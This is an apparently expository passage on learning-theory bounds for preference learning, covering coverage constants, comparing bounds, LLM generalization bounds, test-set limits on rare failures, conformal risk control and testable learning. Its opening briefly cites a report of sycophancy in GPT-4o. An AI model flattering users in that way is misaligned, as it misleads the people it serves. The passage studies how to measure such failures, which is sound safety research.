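Both failures were common enough to affect ordinary use or show up in a test, but the coverage bounds also depend on much rarer responses. If a model behaves badly in one conversation in 100,000, a test with 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no example. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each person had one conversation a week, the behavior would occur about 5,000 times a week.

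## What can be inferred from a bound with an unknown constant

A theorem about preference learning could be used to certify that a particular model is good enough to release, to guide the design of a training method, or to explain why a method works. *The State of Tight Bounds*, a blog post by the computer scientist John Langford, gives nearly the same list for learning theory in general. In his view, bounds computed from held-out test data are the best for judging a trained predictor but help little with design or understanding, while bounds computed from training data are more useful for those two purposes.

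### Certificates

A certificate requires a value or an upper limit for every term. Suppose a developer knows that the reward error ε is 0.01 but doesn't know the coverage C. The template √(C · ε²) still implies that regret is at most 0.1 if C is at most 100. This condition on C is a useful target, but the bound certifies nothing until someone establishes that C meets it.

A developer can sometimes bound C by choosing a modest comparator. For example, the ideal best-of-100 policy described earlier has a C of at most 100 by construction. The error against true human reward, ε, is then still unknown. A machine-checked proof verifies that a theorem's conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true.

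Calling a term a constant can also obscure its size. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, criticize reporting how a bound depends on accuracy while treating everything else as a constant. Their example is importance sampling over H steps, where the sufficient number of samples grows with the per-step density ratio raised to the power H. If the data come from random choices between two actions and the target policy always takes the same one, the ratio is 2 per step. This multiplies the sufficient number of samples by 1,024 for 10 steps and by about a billion for 30.

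In that example, though, the situation is the same at every step, so a moderate dataset is enough to learn each action's reward, however many steps there are. The factor of a billion comes from importance sampling, which treats every sequence of actions as a separate learning problem. Other methods avoid this factor. A huge constant is therefore a reason to distrust a certificate, but it doesn't show that the task is hard.

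### What holds whatever the constant

Impossibility results can guide design without any estimate of coverage. In 2019, Chen and Jiang conjectured that good coverage and a realizable class of value functions are not enough to learn from a fixed dataset. Jiang and Xie report that Foster and colleagues later proved the conjecture. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore needs another assumption, even if coverage is good. The lower bound on regret in terms of coverage also means that no algorithm can make coverage irrelevant on every problem. Neither result implies that a method will fail on a particular problem.

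Two constants can also be ordered when neither value is known. A method that needs data covering only the comparator policy has a weaker requirement than one that needs data covering every policy, because the comparator is one of those policies. The ordering doesn't show how far apart the constants are, so they could be 2 and 3 or 2 and 10^470.

The rate of a bound is enough to infer the factor by which more data shrinks it, even when the constant is unknown. If the bound is √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons, four times as many comparisons halve it for any C. But if C is a million, going from 10,000 comparisons to 40,000 lowers the bound from 10 to 5, which is still vacuous when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The amount of data needed before a better rate gives a smaller bound also depends on the constants. A bound of 100/√n shrinks faster than one of 1/n^(1/4), but is smaller only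 when n exceeds 100 million.

Langford defends this kind of rough guidance in *Interesting Papers at SODA 2009* (2009), a page of blog posts that includes one on the uses of learning theory. He accepts that worst-case bounds tend to be loose, but has found theory most useful in its crudest forms, such as determining whether a problem requires exploration. He also argues that considering theory when designing an algorithm can reduce the tuning it needs. χPO is consistent with this, since it was less sensitive than DPO to badly chosen settings.

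### Comparing two upper bounds

Theorists often present one method as better than another because its bound is smaller. Hal Daumé's blog post *comparing bounds* (2010) illustrates the problem with a guessing game. Alice is thinking of a number between 1 and 10, and Bob of a number between 1 and 100. Alice has the lower upper bound, but her number could be 9 and Bob's 5. Daumé still compares bounds in practice, by ignoring constant factors and looking at how each bound grows with the size of the problem. He is more willing to do so when the proofs use similar techniques, because a difference between the bounds is then less likely to come from the analysis.

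Daumé worries more about bounds that start from different measures of training error. For example, Song and colleagues' bounds for DPO and RLHF both multiply a coverage constant by a reward error ε, but ε is the error of the implicit reward for DPO and of a separate reward model for RLHF. Suppose the constants are 100 for DPO and 10 for RLHF, and the errors are 0.001 and 0.05. The bounds are then 0.1 and 0.5, so RLHF has the worse bound despite its better coverage. One commenter on Daumé's post concluded that bounds are comparable only if they share the same "if" clause.

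A lower bound can settle the comparison between two methods. If one method's regret is at most 0.1 on some problem and the other's is at least 0.2 on the same problem, the first method is better there. The four-response example used to separate χPO from DPO has this form, so it is better evidence than two upper bounds, but only for problems like that one.

Choosing a setting by minimizing a bound is also risky, because the setting that minimizes the bound may not minimize the true error. A commenter on *The State of Tight Bounds* gives the example "error ≤ 1 + θ²", where θ is a model's parameter. This bound is always true, since an error rate can't exceed 1, but minimizing it sets θ to zero for no good reason. Another commenter reports that the researcher Matthias Seeger found bounds whose shape didn't match the true error as a setting varied, so their lowest point was in the wrong place.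 Langford replied that the danger grows as the bound gets looser, and conceded that theorists didn't fully understand which bounds are sensible to minimize.

Best-of-N is an example from preference learning. The theorem correctly implies that one can draw too many responses, but it was a poor guide to the limit in the experiments with the ArmoRM reward model.

### Explanations and worst cases

If a bound explains why training succeeds, the quantities in it should vary with success. A worst-case bound can fail to do so because the worst case never arises. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate a worst-case requirement of more than 10^25 steps of experience for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, but PPO and DQN each solved the task in under 1.5 million.

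They also tested whether the bounds could explain the benefit of a good starting policy, a setting closer to preference learning. They started PPO from pretrained policies in 82 environments and compared the change in training time with the change in each bound. The effective horizon predicted the effect accurately. The covering length, the measure most like global coverage, gave very inaccurate predictions, and the other three bounds don't depend on the starting policy. A quantity can therefore be useful in a proof without explaining what happens in practice.

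Whether the theory came before or after the observation also matters. Langford acknowledges seeing many papers in which the algorithm clearly came first and the theory was added to improve the chance of publication. A theorem proved after the fact can show that one mechanism is sufficient to produce a result, but other mechanisms may be sufficient too. This applies to the gap between online and offline training, which Song and colleagues already knew about when they proposed their explanation.

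### The precedent of generalization bounds

Theorists have faced a similar problem with neural networks for decades. A generalization bound caps a model's error on new data at its training error plus a complexity term. In classical theory, that term depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. If a network has a VC dimension of 10 million and trains on 50,000 images, a term of the form √(VC dimension/number of images) is about 14. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, yet such networks often do well on new images.

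One defense of these bounds is that they identify what matters even though their constants are loose. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested that claim by training more than 10,000 image classifiers. They varied seven settings, such as depth and learning rate, and compared over 40 complexity measures with the generalization gap (error on new data minus training error). A good measure should increase with the gap, giving a positive rank correlation.

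| Measure | Correlation with the gap, all settings | Correlation when only depth varies |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.91 |
| Spectral bound (how much each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 | −0.91 |
| Path norm (total weight along paths through the network) | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| PAC-Bayes bound (sensitivity to random changes in the weights) | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Sharpness bound (sensitivity to the worst small change) | 0.40 | 0.82 |
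| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| The true gap plus a little noise, for comparison | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Deeper networks had a larger VC dimension and a larger spectral bound but tended to generalize better, so better constants could not make either measure a good explanation of generalization. The measures based on sharpness did much better, which shows that a numerically useless bound can still contain a quantity that helps predict generalization.

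Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that averages are too lenient, because a theory should hold across the whole range of conditions it covers. They used more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments to score 24 measures by their worst performance under any of the changes tested, a severe standard because one bad case is enough to fail. None beat a coin flip, and each was wrong every time for at least one kind of change. When they looked at one setting at a time, most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but none was reliable throughout for width and depth. They also cite published bounds that grow with the size of the training set while the actual generalization gap shrinks, which counters the defense that bounds at least get the direction right.

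Their example of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, shows why a bound may predict error without explaining it. One bound on the classifier's error is proportional to the size of the learned weights. Halving every weight after training would halve the formula's value without changing any classifications. The size of the weights reflects how easy the data were to separate, but does not cause errors. Density ratios have a similar weakness, because harmless changes in wording can make them very large.

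Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that the difficulty is partly unavoidable. Suppose a class of models can label 100 equally common inputs in any way, and the training set contains 50 of them. A model that fits those 50 perfectly might be right about all the others or none, so its true error could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. The training set and the model are the same in every case. Their theorem covers any bound computed only from the training set, the trained model and the model class. When the number of training examples is at most half the VC dimension of the class, no such bound can be close to the true error for every algorithm and distribution, and the failures are not confined to a few unusual cases. They conclude that a tight bound needs assumptions about the data or the algorithm. A rare response that never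 appears in the preference data poses a similar problem.

### Non-vacuous bounds for language models

Later bounds escaped vacuity by using a complexity term that researchers could compute. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the size of the compressed model. With m independent training documents, their bound has the form

expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ · √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

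Here Δ is the range of the loss, δ is the allowed failure probability, and ln(1/P) is at most about 0.69 times the number of bits needed to store the model. For example, suppose there are 8 million documents and the loss is the share of tokens the model guesses wrong, so Δ is 1. For an 800-million-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter, the second term is about 24. Compressing the model to a million bits reduces it to 0.21.

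Lotfi and colleagues achieved this kind of compression by training only a small number of adjustable values, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with more than 800 million parameters. For bounds on log loss, which has no upper limit, they also mixed the model's predictions with random guesses so that no token could receive a tiny probability. The bounds apply to these altered models. "Non-vacuous" here means better than random guessing, which is a weak requirement. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a bound showing that the model gets at most 99% of tokens wrong would qualify.

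Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, note that the earlier compressed models wrote low-quality text. They derive bounds based on the number of tokens instead of documents. Replacing the 8 million documents in the formula above with 9 billion tokens would give a model of about 1.1 billion bits the same penalty that a model of one million bits had before. They could therefore compress models less and still obtain non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, including ones used in practice.

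These bounds certify how well a model predicts text like its training text, but they don't limit how often it is wrong or harmful. Researchers eventually replaced vacuous bounds with useful ones by substituting the size of a file for an unhelpful complexity term, which is encouraging for preference learning in one respect. A similar bound could limit a reward model's error in predicting labels on responses like those in its training data, although a held-out test already measures that error more directly. The bound would not show how well the data cover π*.

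### Guarantees whose terms are all observed

Bounding a classifier's error with new test data requires no complexity term. Jiang and Xie point out that, for a fixed classifier and n independent test examples, the measured error rate is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is 1.4 percentage points.

The limit is much tighter when failures are rare. A model with a failure rate of p passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. For n = 10,000, this probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so zero failures gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 0.03%. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends using such test-set bounds when reporting results.

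The limit holds only for the distribution that supplied the test prompts. If some kinds of prompt are up to 100 times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate in real use could be 3%. This factor of 100 is a density ratio, so a limit for real use depends on an unknown coverage constant whenever users' prompts are distributed differently from the test prompts. The limit also assumes that the test results are independent. If the 10,000 prompts are minor variations on 100 templates, and the model either always passes or always fails on a given template, the test contains only 100 independent results and the limit is about 3%.

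The discussion below *The State of Tight Bounds* raises a subtler problem, based on an argument by the statistician Radford Neal. The 95% confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a correct limit, not the probability that a model with a perfect score is within the limit. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate models that each fail on 0.05% of prompts. About seven will pass all 10,000 tests by luck, and all seven exceed the 0.03% limit calculated from a perfect score. Allowing for the choice among 1,000 candidates raises the limit to about 0.1%.

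*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) turns test data into a rule for choosing a setting, such as how strictly to filter a model's answers. Each answer has a loss between 0 and 1 that cannot rise as the filter becomes stricter. The developer measures the losses on n calibration examples and picks the most permissive filter for which

(sum of losses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

*CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, explains that the expected loss on a new example is then at most α if the calibration and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. With 999 calibration examples and a target of 1%, the filter may let through at most nine harmful answers. With fewer than 99, no filter qualifies, even one that lets through no harmful answers. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses the same result to control a safety measure. It treats language models as black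 boxes, so it doesn't need their probabilities.

The guarantee is an average, so a harm rate of 1% overall is compatible with a harmful answer every time on 1% of topics. The average can also look better than it is when a model often declines to answer. If a model answers only 10% of prompts and 1% of all prompts lead to harm, one in ten of its answers is harmful. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) therefore considers the risk among the answers that the system gives. That risk may not fall steadily as the filter becomes stricter, so the paper uses a related method that tests candidate thresholds with upper confidence bounds.

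*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a method that learns a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, trains a policy, and then tests the policy's safety using an upper confidence bound on cost. In experiments on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability. The test doesn't require knowing coverage, because it uses the trained policy's own behavior. But to the extent that the costs come from a learned model, the guarantee applies to that model's scores. If the cost model gives low scores to some kind of harm, testing on more prompts won't reveal it.

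### Algorithms that check their own assumptions

An algorithm can also keep an assumption but test it, and abstain if the test fails. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced this idea, called testable learning, in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022). They pair a learning algorithm with a tester. If the assumption holds, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4. If the tester accepts a data source with probability at least 1/4, the learner almost always comes within ε of the best error rate in its class on that source, whether or not the assumption holds.

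In testable learning, the tester may accept data that violates the assumption, as long as the learner works on it. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) notes that no algorithm can verify that an arbitrary data source follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A source that picks from an enormous fixed list of Gaussian samples would look the same as a true Gaussian source in any realistic dataset, but the tester may accept it if the learner still works. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) extends testable learning to learners that decide whether to accept a new test distribution, the problem that limits ordinary safety tests.

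*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel and Klivans, 2025) presents methods for testing assumptions about label errors. One of its efficient algorithms learns linear classifiers when each label's chance of being flipped is below one half and can depend on the input. The paper also shows that checking an assumption can be far harder than learning. If every label is a coin flip, learning is trivial because all classifiers are equally good, but confirming that no classifier could do better than chance takes more than polynomial time. A developer whose reward model correctly predicts 70% of comparisons faces a similar difficulty in showing that the remaining errors are noise and not a pattern the model missed.

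These results mostly concern linear classifiers and similarly simple models. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) argues for using self-certifying algorithms much more widely, but besides itself and a companion paper, it identifies only two papers that apply the idea outside learning.

In preference learning, the coverage lower bound limits what a self-checking algorithm could do. The bound comes from an example in which two rare responses look the same to the learner, but one is much better. Without further information, a self-checking algorithm would have to reject the dataset or guarantee low regret only against policies that seldom give either response. A large language model has a vast number of rare responses, so an algorithm that required low regret against every policy would almost always reject the dataset. An algorithm that used a less demanding comparator policy could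 accept more often, but it would still need new human labels wherever the existing comparisons don't show which response is better.
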